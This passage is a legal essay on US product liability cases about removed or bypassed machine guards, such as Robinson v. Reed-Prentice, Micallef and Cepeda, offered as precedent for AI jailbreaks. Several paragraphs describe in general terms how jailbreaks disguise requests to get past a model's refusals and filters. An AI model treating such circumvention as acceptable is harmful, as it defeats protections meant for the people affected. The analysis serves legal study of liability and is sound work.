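# Removed machine guards and product tampering cases as precedent for AI jailbreaks

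## The legal and technical ideas the cases rely on

Product liability is the part of American tort law (the law of compensation for injuries) under which companies pay for harm that their products cause. State courts made most of it, case by case, and it still differs from state to state. In one group of cases, company A sells a product with a safety feature, and B defeats the feature, meaning that B removes, disables, bypasses or tricks it so that it no longer protects anyone. B or a third person, C, then gets hurt, and courts must decide when A has to pay.

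Courts answered this question mostly in cases about factory machines, where B was typically an employer with a production target and C was the worker at the machine. Developers of AI models now face a version of the same question because users keep finding ways around the models' safeguards.

In each of these cases, the manufacturer can argue that the product was safe when sold. The strength of that argument depends on what "safe" includes. If it includes resistance to tampering, a product with a safety feature that was easier to defeat than that of a sensible design was already flawed when sold. If it only means safe for people who leave the feature alone, the argument succeeds. Much of the disagreement between courts is about which meaning to use.

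### Defective design and the risk-utility test

Section 402A of the Second Restatement (1965) and the Third Restatement's volume on products (1998) come up in nearly all the cases. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, publishes the Restatements, which summarize the law but bind nobody until a court adopts them. CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a chapter of an open law textbook, reprints the main rules of both. Under the Third, a manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as one bottle with a hairline crack. A design defect is a flaw in the plan itself, present in every unit, that makes the product not reasonably safe. Inadequate warnings or instructions can also make a product defective. Suits over defeated guards (physical barriers that keep people away from a machine's dangerous parts)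 are mainly about design, because a guard that comes off with a screwdriver does so on every machine of that model.

An injured person can challenge a design in negligence, by showing that the company did not take reasonable care, or in strict liability, which concerns the product rather than the company's conduct. Section 402A imposes strict liability even on a seller who took "all possible care". Sharkey explains in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that this rule suited the typical case of 1965, in which a single unit had been made incorrectly. Courts then measured the product against what an ordinary consumer would expect. Consumers have no clear expectations about how a moulding press should be laid out, though, and courts moved towards the risk-utility test, which weighs a design's dangers against its usefulness, given the safer designs that were feasible. About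 half the states have now dropped or restricted the consumer test in favour of risk-utility, according to Clune's *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations* (2024).

New York's version of the test comes from a case about a circular saw accident. Carlton Voss was cutting boards when the blade hit a knot and the saw jumped about 18 inches. The spring-loaded guard closed as its maker intended, but the part of the blade it left exposed severed part of his thumb. The saw carried the Underwriters Laboratories logo, but Voss's expert measured 53 degrees of exposed blade, and the laboratory's standard allowed 45. The trial judge dismissed the strict liability claim, and the jury rejected the negligence claim. New York's highest court ordered a new trial on strict liability, so the company could still be held liable for the saw despite winning on negligence.

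The standard, as Judge Jasen stated it in *Voss v. Black & Decker Manufacturing Co* (1983), is whether a reasonable person who knew of the defect at the time of manufacture would conclude that the product's utility did not outweigh the risk of marketing it in that form. A jury may consider:

- the product's utility to the public and to the individual user
- how likely it is to cause injury
- whether a safer design was available
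- whether a safer product could stay functional and reasonably priced
- whether the plaintiff could have avoided the injury by careful use
- how aware of the danger the plaintiff can be presumed to have been
- how well the maker could spread the cost of a safer design

Nobody had tampered with Voss's guard, but the case is relevant because courts can apply the same balancing test to a guard that was too easy to remove. The user's own carelessness is one factor in that test and does not by itself end the claim.

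The plaintiff must show that harm was substantially likely and that a safer design was feasible. A later New York case about drain cleaner shows how hard the second part can be to prove. Yun Tung Chow, a restaurant worker who could not read English, poured a solution of pure lye down a blocked drain without following the label, and lost the sight of his left eye when it splashed back. The makers asked for summary judgment, a ruling that ends a claim without trial because no jury could reasonably find for the other side. They argued that the product was simply lye, which everyone knows is dangerous. Chief Judge Lippman (2011), in *Yun Tung Chow v Reckitt & Colman, Inc*, refused, reasoning that a product can be so dangerous, and its misuse so foreseeable, that a jury could fault its sale to laypeople even with good warnings.

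Judge Smith agreed with the result but thought Chow would lose at trial on his evidence. Chow's expert had proposed a 3 to 5 percent lye solution and conceded that it would take "somewhat longer" to clear a drain. Smith's view was that a safer version has to be as useful as the original. Other New York judges have applied the same idea to interlocks, devices that stop a machine from running while its guard is open or missing. New York Appellate Digest reports a decision that a table saw was not defective for lacking an interlock, because fitting one would have made the saw unusable for some cuts.

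The argument behind this is economic. Ausness writes in *Danger Is My Business* that makers need not build the safest product that technology permits; they need to spend more on safety only as long as the extra spending costs less than the accidents it prevents. The Third Restatement includes a "reasonable alternative design" in its definition of a design defect. Sharkey notes that courts have not widely adopted the requirement in that strict form, although most weigh risk against utility in some way. Even the Third Restatement discusses an exception for products, such as an exploding cigar, that are so dangerous and so nearly useless that a court could find them defective without a safer version to compare them with.

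### Causation and the later wrongdoer

A defect must also cause the injury closely enough that it is fair to hold the company responsible, which lawyers call proximate cause. In Jasen's formulation, the defect must be a "substantial factor" in the injury. An injury can have several substantial factors, so B's bad behaviour does not by itself free A from liability. Chow's mishandling of the lye would have defeated his claim only if it had been the sole proximate cause.

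Some later acts, however, are so extraordinary that courts treat them as replacing A's conduct as the cause of the harm. Such an act "breaks the chain", and A owes nothing. Deliberate wrongdoing breaks it more readily than carelessness does, on the reasoning that A could not control B and that B made a choice. Section 449 of the Second Restatement contains a large exception. If the likelihood of such an act is what made A careless, the act does not excuse A, even if it is a crime. For example, the maker of a lock that any key will open can hardly avoid liability by blaming a burglar, because the risk of burglary is what makes the lock a bad one.

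Judges can disagree about all this even on the same facts. Patrick Anderson lost his right arm in a machine that made plastic bottles. The machine dripped molten waste, called "drool", which workers had to check for and remove at least every fifteen minutes. They pulled it out with a hooked stick through a three-inch gap between guards. If the stick jarred the safety doors, the whole machine shut off, sometimes for two hours. Somebody had removed the guards, which had been held on by three small screws, and this widened the gap to six inches, enough for an arm.

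Judge Berch (1999), writing for the majority of an Arizona appeals court in *Anderson v. Nissei ASB Mach. Co., Ltd*, held that the jury could find the removal of the guards foreseeable and the maker's design a cause of the injury, even though Anderson was reaching for a stuck bottle and not for drool when the machine closed on him. Judge Thompson dissented, arguing that an owner who disables a safety feature to keep up production is responsible for the result, and that a maker does not have to build a tamper-proof machine. The dissent is strong on the evidence, since no witness knew who had removed the guards or why. It is less convincing on the principle, because somebody will take off a guard that obstructs a chore the machine itself creates four times an hour.

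Arizona law helped Anderson because a modification bars recovery there only if it was unforeseeable. In Missouri, as Berch acknowledged, a seller is not liable when a third party's change makes a safe product unsafe, even if the change was foreseeable.

### Altered products in the two Restatements

Section 402A covers a product only if it "is expected to and does reach the user or consumer without substantial change". This wording leaves unclear whether a press reached "the user" unchanged if it arrived at a factory intact but lost its safety gate before the injured worker used it. It also leaves unclear how to treat a maker who fully expected the gate to come off. The drafters expressly took no position on products that the seller expects others to process or substantially change, or on injuries to bystanders. Under a comment to the section, quoted in Fischer (1979), a product is not defective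 "when it is safe for normal handling and consumption", and the seller is not liable for abnormal handling. This is the background to the substantial modification defence, which New York adopted in *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980). Under that defence, a maker is not liable when a later alteration turned a safe product into a dangerous one.

The Third Restatement takes a different approach in comment p to section 2, which says that misuse, alteration and modification "are not discrete doctrines", as quoted by PropertyCasualty360 (2014), a trade publication for insurers. A court asks how the misuse or change bears on three ordinary issues: whether the product was defective, whether the defect caused the harm, and how to divide the blame. Courts usually divide blame by comparative fault, which reduces the award in proportion to the plaintiff's share. Makers therefore have to design for foreseeable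 misuse, meaning wrong uses they could reasonably have expected. However, some conduct is so unreasonable, unusual and costly to avoid that a maker has no duty to design against it.

Courts do not always agree on which misuse is foreseeable. In Compliance Magazine's *When Is Misuse Reasonably Foreseeable?* gives examples from David Owen's treatise on product liability. Hurling a beer bottle at a utility pole was unforeseeable. Rocking a vending machine until it fell on someone was foreseeable in one case and unforeseeable in another. Disabling a machine's safety devices is listed as foreseeable. The article therefore advises manufacturers to consider safety devices that are difficult to disable where users are fairly likely to disable them, and to warn users as well. Misuse that nobody predicted at the time of sale can become foreseeable as incidents accumulate, and a manufacturer that learns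 of it may then owe its customers a warning, a retrofit or a recall.

The older approach is still in use. *Product Liability and Safety* (Keenan, Graham and Berglund, 2026), a guide to current American practice, lists material alteration as a complete bar to recovery, separate from unforeseeable misuse.

### Why injured workers sue the machine's maker

In many of these accidents, the employer who took the guard off or left it off is most to blame, but the worker usually cannot sue that employer. Workers' compensation, an insurance system that every state runs in some form, pays medical bills and part of lost wages regardless of fault, but nothing for pain and suffering. In exchange, the worker gives up the right to sue the employer, with narrow exceptions that often require something close to deliberate injury. This exchange doesn't protect the machine's maker, so the worker sues the maker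 instead.

In Anderson's case, the jury set his damages at $3.25 million and assigned 21 percent of the fault to the maker, 25 percent to Anderson and 54 percent to his employer. The maker's share of the damages comes to $682,500.

Most injuries from a defeated AI safeguard would involve no such bar to suing. The victim could sue the person who got around the safeguard, if anyone can identify that person and there is money to collect. Some of the pressure that led injured workers to sue manufacturers is therefore missing, which is a reason for caution in applying the machine cases to AI.

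### Guards, interlocks and refusals

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) standards in Anderson's case required fixed guards to be "not readily removable" and movable guards to have an interlock. The simplest interlock is a switch in the machine's control circuit. Opening the guard breaks the circuit and stops the motor. People defeat such switches with tape, a spare key or a short piece of wire. The guards on Anderson's machine met neither requirement, because they were easy to remove and had no interlock to keep the machine from running without them.

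The closest thing to a machine guard on an AI model is a refusal, a response that declines a harmful request. Developers train the model on examples and feedback until it usually declines certain kinds of request. This training does not reliably erase the underlying knowledge, so a model that declines to explain something may still be able to explain it. Developers often add filters, separate programs that screen what the user types or what the model is about to return and block the exchange when it looks dangerous.

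A jailbreak is input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. The user generally disguises the request or puts it in a context where the model's training no longer leads it to refuse. Both layers can fail this way. When the model runs on the developer's own computers, a jailbreak does not change it, and the next user meets the same safeguards. This is more like reaching around a machine guard than removing it, and so closer to misuse than to alteration.

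Product liability also requires a product, and courts are still deciding whether an AI system is one. They have traditionally looked for a tangible article and treated services differently. Sharkey would set that test aside and classify AI as a product because of the scale of harm it can cause. Any comparison with machine guards assumes that courts can also classify AI as a product, for Sharkey's reason or another.

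Sharkey also finds a precedent for holding developers responsible after others have changed their models. In *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries* (2019), the Supreme Court held that the maker of a turbine sold without asbestos parts could have a duty to warn about those that someone else added later. Sharkey compares the added asbestos to abusive images that a downstream user might use to fine-tune, or further train, an image generator. The analogy is weaker than it looks, partly because *DeVries* was a maritime case about warnings. The duty that the Court recognised also applies where the product requires the dangerous part, whereas no image generator needs abusive images to work.

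## Robinson v. Reed-Prentice: an employer cuts a hole in a safety gate

New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, adopted the substantial modification defence in a case about a machine that moulded plastic beads. The court ruled for the maker even though the maker knew that its customer cut holes in the safety gates of these machines.

### The machine and the bead line

In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice Division of Package Machinery Co*, Chief Judge Cooke (1980) describes an injection moulding machine, which melts plastic pellets and forces the liquid into a mould. The two halves of the mould sat on plates called platens. Hydraulic pressure drove one platen against the other, which stayed still, and a plunger pushed in the hot plastic. Once the plastic had set, the moving platen drew back so that the operator could take out the finished piece by hand.

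A rolling metal gate with a Plexiglas window covered the whole mould area. Its interlocks controlled the hydraulic pump, so the platens came together only when the gate was closed. This design complied with New York's industrial code.

Plastic Jewel Parts Co bought the machine in 1965 to mould beads directly onto nylon cord, which ran from spools at the back of the machine through the mould. After each cycle the operator pulled the beads out and set fresh cord in their place. Plastic Jewel wanted one continuous string, but a string still attached to the cord in the mould could not pass through a solid gate. The company therefore cut an opening of about 6 by 14 inches in the gate's Plexiglas and drew the beads out through it.

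The interlocks still worked after this change, but they no longer protected the operator. They responded only to whether the gate was closed, so with the gate shut, the platens would come together even if the operator had an arm through the hole.

Gerald Robinson was 17 and had recently arrived from South Carolina, where he had been an itinerant farm worker. He had worked at Plastic Jewel for about three weeks when, on October 15, 1971, his hand went through the hole and the mould closed on it. It is unclear from the trial record how his hand got there.

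Robinson sued Reed-Prentice, which brought in his employer, Plastic Jewel, to share the cost of any damages. The jury found for Robinson and assigned 40 percent of the liability to Reed-Prentice and the rest to Plastic Jewel. An intermediate court upheld that finding but ordered a new trial on damages unless Robinson accepted a smaller award, which he did. The Court of Appeals then dismissed the whole case by six votes to one.

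### What Reed-Prentice knew

Shortly before the purchase, representatives of Reed-Prentice visited the plant and saw two identical machines with holes in their gates. The plant manager explained the problem to a salesman and asked whether Reed-Prentice could design a gate that suited the work. In a letter to Plastic Jewel, Reed-Prentice complained that the customer had "completely flaunted the safeties built into this machine" and said of changes, "we will make none in our safety setup".

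Judge Fuchsberg, who dissented, added details that the majority left out. Plastic Jewel had bought three such machines before this one and altered them all in the same way. The two companies negotiated the sale in the factory, within sight of the altered machines. Plastic Jewel had often asked the maker for a change that would make the hole unnecessary.

Robinson's expert described two design changes. Dual hand controls, which let a machine run only while the operator presses two widely spaced buttons, one with each hand, would have cost $200. Converting the gate from horizontal to vertical, so that the beads could leave without a dangerously wide opening, would have cost $400 to $500. Reed-Prentice charged $28,000 for each machine, so the more expensive change would have cost less than 2 percent of the price.

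### The steps of the holding

Cooke first reasoned that a court judges a design as it was when the product left the maker. When Reed-Prentice sold the machine, the gate covered the mould and the interlocks worked, and the accident would have been impossible if Plastic Jewel had left them alone. The machine was therefore not defective when it was sold, and Reed-Prentice was not responsible for what Plastic Jewel did to it afterwards.

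Cooke next wrote that, on "closer analysis", Robinson's complaint concerned the employer's independent act and not the machine's design. Robinson's lawyers had argued that the maker was responsible for this act because it was foreseeable. Cooke replied that foreseeability is irrelevant where a third party abuses a product by "consciously bypassing built-in safety features". In Cooke's view, even if an employer can be expected to sacrifice safety to its production needs, the employer is still responsible for that choice.

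That ended the strict liability claim. On negligence, Cooke accepted that makers must design for some uses they did not intend, but held that they need not build a product that nobody can abuse or a safety feature that nobody can circumvent. They also need not follow a product through the chain of distribution to make sure users do not adapt it. A maker is not responsible for alterations that destroy the usefulness of a key safety feature, "however foreseeable that modification may have been". Cooke thought any other rule would amount to absolute liability for every injury involving a product.

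Finally, Cooke addressed sympathy for the worker. He acknowledged that Robinson could not sue Plastic Jewel, but held that this gave courts "no license" to make the manufacturer insure against a customer's abuse.

In *Hoover v New Holland N. Am., Inc*, Abdus-Salaam (2014) later wrote that to win summary judgment on this defence, a maker must establish that the product was free of defects when sold, that a later modification made it unsafe, and that the modification was the proximate cause of the injury.

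Cooke cited statutes and cases from other states in support, but his use of an Arizona statute is open to question. Arizona takes foreseeability into account, as Anderson's case showed, so the citation supports a defence based on alteration but not one that ignores foreseeability.

The more serious difficulty is the finding that the machine was safe when sold, because its safety depended on what the buyer was going to do with it. The gate gave complete protection during ordinary moulding. But this buyer planned to mould beads on a cord, and the seller knew the machine could not do that with its gate intact. Fuchsberg suggested in a footnote that a maker with actual notice of a special use might have to take precautions suited to that use. Cooke noted that the machine "as designed, contracted for and delivered" made no provision for an opening, which supports the reply that Plastic Jewel got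 the machine it had ordered. That is a good answer to a buyer who complains about the gate, but Robinson was not a party to the contract.

### How the court reconciled the rule with Micallef

Four years earlier, the same judge had written the opinion that made foreseeable misuse part of New York design law. *Micallef v. Miehle Co* (Cooke, 1976) concerned a 150-foot printing press that could print at least 20,000 sheets an hour. Its operator, Paul Micallef, noticed what printers call a "hickie", a foreign object on the printing plate that blemishes every page. He tried to remove it in the usual way, by holding a piece of plastic lightly against the spinning plate. The rollers pulled in the plastic and his hand.

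The press had no guard at that spot. Printers chased hickies with the press running because restarting it took at least three hours. The maker's representatives had watched Micallef's co-workers chase hickies this way. An engineer testified that at least three kinds of guard would have protected Micallef's hand without hindering the job. Two of them had been on the market for more than 30 years.

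Micallef would have lost under an older New York rule that a maker had no duty to protect people from an obvious danger, but the court abandoned that rule. It held that a maker must take reasonable care to avoid unreasonable risks when people use a product as intended, and also in "an unintended yet reasonably foreseeable use". Reasonable care depends on the likelihood and gravity of harm, weighed against the burden of preventing it. Cooke added that responsibility belongs with whoever was in the best position to eliminate the danger. The court ordered a new trial, partly because of errors in the jury instructions.

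In both accidents, production pressure led workers to put their hands near moving parts, the maker had seen the practice, and an expert described protection that would have let the work continue. Cooke separated the cases by distinguishing a use from an alteration. The example in *Robinson* is a screwdriver, whose maker must foresee that people will pry open cans with it and must make the shank strong enough. If the shank snaps, the weakness was in the tool from the start, whereas Plastic Jewel cut the hole in the gate later. The same reasoning applies to the two machines, since the printing press left the factory without a guard and the moulding machine left with one.

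Abdus-Salaam confirmed in 2014 that foreseeability is irrelevant when someone has substantially modified a safety device, but remains relevant when a manufacturer blames an accident on misuse.

The wording of *Robinson* sometimes blurs this distinction. "Bypassing" and "circumvented" are broader than "modification", since a worker who reaches around an intact guard has bypassed it without altering anything. The court did not have to choose between the broad and narrow readings, because cutting a hole in a gate is an alteration under both. Abdus-Salaam's account favours the narrow reading. The choice would matter for a jailbreak that leaves the AI model itself unchanged. On the narrow reading, a court would ask whether the developer could have foreseen the jailbreak.

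The distinction also has an odd effect on incentives. A maker that fits no guard is responsible for how workers will foreseeably use the bare machine, but a maker can blame the customer if it fits a guard that it knows the customer will cut open before starting work. Fitting the guard does comply with the code and protect other customers whose work suits the gate. For the workers at this plant, though, a machine with a cut gate is about as dangerous as one with no gate.

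### Fuchsberg's dissent

Fuchsberg agreed that no manufacturer has to design a machine that is impossible to abuse. But he objected that the majority had treated the case as essentially one of strict liability, when the jury had also heard two negligence theories unrelated to tamper-proof design.

The first was negligent entrustment, which applies to someone who hands over a dangerous thing while knowing, or having strong reason to believe, that the recipient will misuse it and hurt others. The textbook example is giving a loaded gun to a young boy. Fuchsberg also cited a Michigan decision against General Motors, which had supplied a die set to a small workshop. The court held that the company could be liable if it had reason to know beforehand that the workshop would use the set unsafely. On this theory, a manufacturer could be liable for selling to this particular customer even though the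 gate was sound. Cooke does not address this theory, because his discussion of negligence concerns the design of the machine.

The second theory was failure to warn. Robinson's expert testified that a worker might think a gate with a hole in it still gave adequate protection, or assume that some other device would stop the machine. A 17-year-old new to the job might not realise that the machine could draw a hand in. Reed-Prentice could hardly rely on Plastic Jewel to explain these dangers, since Plastic Jewel had already put output ahead of safety on three other machines.

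Fuchsberg rejected the prediction of limitless liability because Reed-Prentice had actual knowledge of the practice, and few makers will know as much about what a customer intends to do. The trial judge had similarly instructed the jury that even a maker that complied with the state code could be negligent if it had reason to anticipate the alteration and either did not adequately warn of the danger or did not prevent the alteration when it reasonably could have.

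Entrustment is the harder of the two theories to apply. Taken literally, it requires a manufacturer to turn away a paying customer, and a refusal would not have protected the people working at the three machines already in the plant. But Reed-Prentice had options besides refusing the sale, and the prospect of paying for a crushed hand would have given it a reason to offer the $200 controls.

### Who bears the cost

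The best argument for the rule is that Plastic Jewel chose to cut the hole, benefited from the faster work and could see the danger every day, while Reed-Prentice had no control over the machine after delivery. The Court of Appeals restated the rationale in *Liriano v. Hobart Corp* (1998), explaining that manufacturers are responsible for their deliberate design choices because they are best placed to anticipate reasonable uses, but they do not have to guarantee that later owners will not alter the product.

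This argument is stronger because machines stay in use for so long. In *Lovelace v. Ametek Inc* (1985), a New York Appellate Division case, the accident happened sixty years after the extractor was made. The machine was designed not to start until its covers were closed. By the time of the accident, someone had moved an interlock rod out of position, which the maker's reliability director called "not an easy feat", and had welded the locking device so that it no longer worked. The court held that the maker was not responsible even if such tampering was foreseeable. Over sixty years almost any tampering is foreseeable, so a rule based on foreseeability alone would give makers of durable machines little protection.

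In *Robinson* itself, however, Plastic Jewel did not have to pay damages for the alteration it had chosen. It was in the case only because Reed-Prentice had brought it in. When the court dismissed Robinson's claim against Reed-Prentice, it also dismissed Reed-Prentice's claim against Plastic Jewel, which no longer had to pay the 60 percent that the jury had assigned to it. Robinson was left with whatever workers' compensation provided. *Away from Ideology* (Greene, 1993), a survey of product liability defences in New York, uses the case as an example of how sympathetic plaintiffs can lose under a system that critics call lavish.

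It is less clear which company could more easily have prevented the injury. Reed-Prentice designed gates as part of its business and could have solved the problem for a few hundred dollars. But neither opinion explains why Plastic Jewel, which was spending $28,000 on each machine, did not pay somebody else to fit dual hand controls. If it could have, the case for leaving responsibility with the employer is fairly strong. If only the manufacturer could have made the change, the test in *Micallef*, which is based on who could best have eliminated the danger, favors holding Reed-Prentice responsible.

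The rule's main weakness is that it treats a maker that watched its customers defeat a safety feature the same as one that had no idea. The title of *Products Liability*, Baboulis's (1981) note on the case in the *Seton Hall Law Review*, refers to the "Employer's Foreseeable Modification of Machine's Safety Device". Judge Smith, who dissented in the 2014 case because he wanted to apply *Robinson* more strictly, went further and wrote that the misuse was "in fact foreseen", which he regarded as proof of how firm the rule was.

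A court can judge a product as of the time of sale and still consider what the seller knew then about tampering. Reed-Prentice saw the holes before it sold the machine that injured Robinson, so the court could have asked whether a seller with that knowledge should have supplied a different gate. Under such a rule, the maker in *Lovelace* would not have had to predict sixty years of tampering, and Robinson's verdict would have depended on the evidence about cost. New Jersey's courts went further and asked whether the maker could have foreseen the removal of a guard.

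### A bypass switch in Frey

*Frey v. Rockford Safety Equipment Co* (1989), a one-paragraph decision by the Appellate Division, shows how quickly the defence can end a case. The plaintiff worked at a punch press, which drives a ram down onto material. A barrier kept the operator's hands away from the ram. Her employer installed a switch that let the press run without the barrier, and she was injured. She sued the manufacturers of two safety components in the press.

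The court unanimously upheld summary judgment for both defendants. The employer's switch had defeated the purpose of the components, and without it the press could not have run with the plaintiff's hands near the ram. Quoting *Robinson*, the judges said the foreseeability of the change made no difference. Unlike Robinson, whose evidence reached a jury, the plaintiff in *Frey* lost before trial.

The judges did not discuss how hard the switch was to install, or whether a different design would have made the press harder to run without its barrier. They had no reason to under a strict reading of *Robinson*. They mentioned that neither manufacturer knew about the switch. That fact should not matter to the design claim, but it makes the result easier to accept than the one in *Robinson*, where the maker had seen the altered gates.

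*Frey* also extended the defence to failure-to-warn claims, as did several other intermediate courts. In 1998, however, the New York Court of Appeals held that *Robinson* had not settled that question and that a failure-to-warn claim can survive a substantial modification. The court has also limited the defence where a maker builds a product to run without its guard or where the guard was badly designed.

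The change on warnings made the manufacturer's knowledge important again. In *Montufar v. Shiva Automation Service* (1998), decided four months later, an employer had modified a machine so that workers could bypass its safety features. The manufacturer, Dukane Corporation, sought summary judgment based on the modification. The Appellate Division refused because a jury could still find that Dukane had not adequately warned of the danger when it learned of the employer's plan. Fuchsberg had proposed much the same theory for Reed-Prentice eighteen years earlier.

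## Cepeda, Soler and Brown: New Jersey asks whether removal could be foreseen

Before it ruled on altered machines, the Supreme Court of New Jersey held in *Bexiga v. Havir Manufacturing Corp* (1972) that a manufacturer may not leave a feasible safety device to "the haphazard conduct of the ultimate purchaser". The plaintiff, an 18-year-old high school student who worked nights, was using a punch press that Havir had made with nothing to keep hands away from the ram. The ram came down on his right hand when he reached in to straighten a metal disc and his foot touched the pedal. Buyers customarily installed the safety devices, and a statute required factory owners to do so, but an engineer testified that buyers "almost never" did. The device in this case was dual hand controls, of the kind that Robinson's expert proposed. The court made an exception for devices that would make a machine unusable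 for its intended purposes.

Six years later the court took up a machine whose maker had supplied a guard.

### Cepeda: a guard that had to come off during normal work

The Supreme Court of New Jersey's *Cepeda v. Cumberland Engineering Company, Inc.* (1978) concerned a pelletizing machine, which cut strands of plastic into pellets. Two rollers, which one judge compared to an old laundry wringer, drew in the strands and carried them to a spinning drum of knives. Cumberland had bolted a metal guard in front of the rollers, with a horizontal slot that let the strands through but was too narrow for a hand.

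Foremen had to unbolt the guard when the factory switched to a very different colour of plastic or when strands jammed the rollers, so that workers could blow out and scrape the inside of the machine. Some shifts had four colour changes. Only the foremen had the wrench. Putting the guard back took a few minutes, and the work didn't require it because the machine could cut pellets without it.

Jose Cepeda, who was 18, started his shift at midnight on April 3, 1968, and found the guard already off. He did not know who had removed it. After about three hours the plastic caught his left hand and pulled it into the rollers, and he lost four fingers.

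Cepeda argued that Cumberland should have fitted an interlock. His engineering expert said that a machine needs one if its guard must be removed during normal operation and not just for maintenance. An interlock would have cost $25 or $30. Cumberland's vice-president answered that interlocks were used on hinged guards, not on bolted ones that had to be removed with a wrench. The company's safety expert thought nobody would anticipate use without the guard, but he had assumed that it came off only for infrequent major cleanings. On cross-examination he conceded that frequent removal would call for an interlock, which undermined most of the company's defence of its design.

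The jury found that the design was defective and caused the accident. It also found that Cepeda was negligent but that his negligence was not a cause, and it awarded him $125,000. An intermediate appeals court overturned the verdict, reasoning that a manufacturer can expect normal use of its product and is not liable for other people's unforeseeable negligence in running a machine without the guard supplied.

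The Supreme Court disagreed about what was foreseeable. Judge Conford wrote that, "human nature being what it is", a jury could infer that a reasonable maker would expect someone to restart production at some point without replacing the guard. The jury could then weigh that likelihood and the severity of the injury against the low cost of an interlock.

In this analysis a court assumes that the maker knew everything the trial revealed about the design's dangers, even if it did not. But the plaintiff has to show that the misuse was objectively foreseeable, meaning that a reasonable maker could have expected it. Conford cited New York's *Micallef* decision in support. Two years after Conford's opinion, New York's highest court held in *Robinson* that foreseeability does not matter once someone has altered a safety feature.

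Cumberland's expert had also pointed out that people can disable interlocks. Conford reported this without answering it, but the point was weak on these facts. A busy or forgetful foreman had probably left the guard off, and an interlock would have stopped the machine until he put the guard back. Someone who wants to run a machine unguarded is harder to stop, but the court did not have to deal with such a person until *Brown*.

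The court judged the machine as of its sale in 1956, as New York would have done. It said a jury should not hear that, after the accident, a state official had ordered the employer to fit an interlock. But a guard that had to come off so often was already a problem in 1956, and a maker could have seen that by thinking about how customers would clean the machine.

### The worker's own carelessness

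All seven judges agreed that the finding against Cumberland should stand, but they split four to three over Cepeda's own conduct. The majority ordered a new trial on whether he had voluntarily and unreasonably exposed himself to a danger he knew about. If he had, he would lose the whole award. A foreman had once warned him that the machine could take off his hand and arm.

Justice Schreiber, for the other three, called Cepeda's choice illusory. The guard was off when he arrived, and his foreman let him work that way for three hours. Schreiber also thought it made no sense to require an interlock that would have stopped the machine from running without its guard, and then excuse the maker because the worker had used it that way.

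The Supreme Court of New Jersey made Schreiber's view law a year later in *Suter v. San Angelo Foundry & Machine Company* (1979). Frank Suter, part owner of a sheet-metal firm, had reached into a rolling machine and brushed against the lever that started it. The jury found him half at fault, but the court let him keep the full $25,000, holding that an employee doing an assigned task on a factory machine has "no meaningful choice". The employee's carelessness is therefore no defence if he was using the machine in an intended or foreseeable way and a sound design would have prevented the injury.

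*Suter* overruled *Cepeda* on that point and dropped the phrase "unreasonably dangerous" from the jury instruction. Juries would instead decide whether a product was reasonably fit, suitable and safe for its intended or foreseeable purposes. Makers still had a duty to plan for foreseeable use. Justice Clifford, who had been in the *Cepeda* majority, complained that the court had overruled a decision "barely weaned".

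The protection for careless plaintiffs covers employees in industrial settings. Elsewhere, a person who knowingly and unreasonably accepts the danger of a defective product can lose part of the award, or all of it if they were more at fault than the maker. Many people who bypass an AI model's safeguards do so at home and by choice, so a New Jersey court could reduce or deny their award because of their own conduct.

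### Soler: an altered machine and four questions

On December 21, 1984, the Supreme Court of New Jersey decided two cases about altered products, and Justice Handler wrote for the majority in both. One of them, *Soler v. Castmaster, Div. of HPM Corp* (1984), concerned a die-casting machine, which injects molten metal into a two-part mould. Castmaster built the machine to stop after each stage until the operator pressed a button. It had no safety gate or interlock.

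Manuel Soler's employer made the machine automatic by adding a trip wire. Each finished piece dropped onto the wire and started the next cycle. The employer also added a gate that cut the power when open.

Pieces often stuck in the mould. Soler testified that he opened the gate and freed one, and that the machine then started and caught his hand. Before trial he had said that the piece hit the trip wire as it fell. His supervisor, who arrived moments later, testified that Soler's arm was somehow under a closed gate. The trial judge dismissed the case because the employer had created "an entirely different functional machine".

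Handler divided the problem into four questions: whether the original design was defective, whether the alteration was substantial, whether it was foreseeable, and whether the original defect was still a cause of the accident.

Soler's expert testified that even the original, manual machine could start by accident, much as a surge of electricity might override a light switch that is off. A gate with an interlock would have removed that risk at moderate cost without making the machine less useful. A jury could therefore find that the machine was defective before anyone modified it. Castmaster might have struggled to get the claim dismissed even in New York, where a maker relying on the substantial modification defence has to show that its product was free of defects when sold.

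An alteration counted as substantial only if it materially changed the machine's design or function and also affected the danger. Even a major rebuild would not count if the risk to the operator stayed the same. The trip wire probably met the test, because the manual machine came to a definite stop between cycles and the altered one ran continuously.

Castmaster argued that the people who had altered the machine should be held responsible for the injury. Handler replied by extending *Cepeda*'s rule on misuse to alterations. A maker is responsible for injuries that follow from an alteration if it could have foreseen the alteration and could have prevented or reduced the resulting danger. New York had refused to take this step. But Handler said little about how the rule applied to Castmaster. He described no testimony that the maker of a manual machine should have expected its customers to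 add trip wires. On foreseeability, the expert testified that any such machine, manual or automatic, might malfunction with somebody's hand inside.

Castmaster argued that the trip wire alone caused the accident. Handler held that a maker remains liable if the original defect was the sole or a contributing cause, however much the product has changed. An effective interlock would have kept the mould from closing no matter what had signalled it to close, so a jury could find that the lack of one contributed to the accident.

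The employer's gate complicates this, because it was meant to do the job of the gate Castmaster had left out. If the mould closed while the employer's gate was open, that gate failed, and a better one from the factory might have saved Soler's hand. But a factory gate might not have protected him either if he got his arm past a closed gate. The court sent all these disputes to a new trial for a jury to decide, whereas New York judges often end such cases on summary judgment.

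A plaintiff can win against the maker of an altered product in New Jersey in two ways. The plaintiff can show that the product was defective before it was altered and that the original defect helped cause the injury. Or, if the product was safe until someone altered it, the plaintiff can argue that the maker should have foreseen the alteration and designed against it. Soler had evidence for the first argument, so his case is weaker authority on a duty to make safety features hard to defeat than its general language suggests. The second case decided that day depended entirely on that duty.

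### Brown: a gas heater that was easy to strip

Fred Brown was standing near a gas heater in a salvage-yard garage when it flared up and set his clothes on fire. According to the Supreme Court of New Jersey in *Brown v. United States Stove Co* (1984), the heater came with a pilot light tube, a thermocouple valve and a safety shut-off valve, which together stopped the gas if the pressure rose too high. Brown's employer had removed all three about fifteen years before the accident. By the time of the fire, gas was entering the heater at about 100 times the pressure it was built for.

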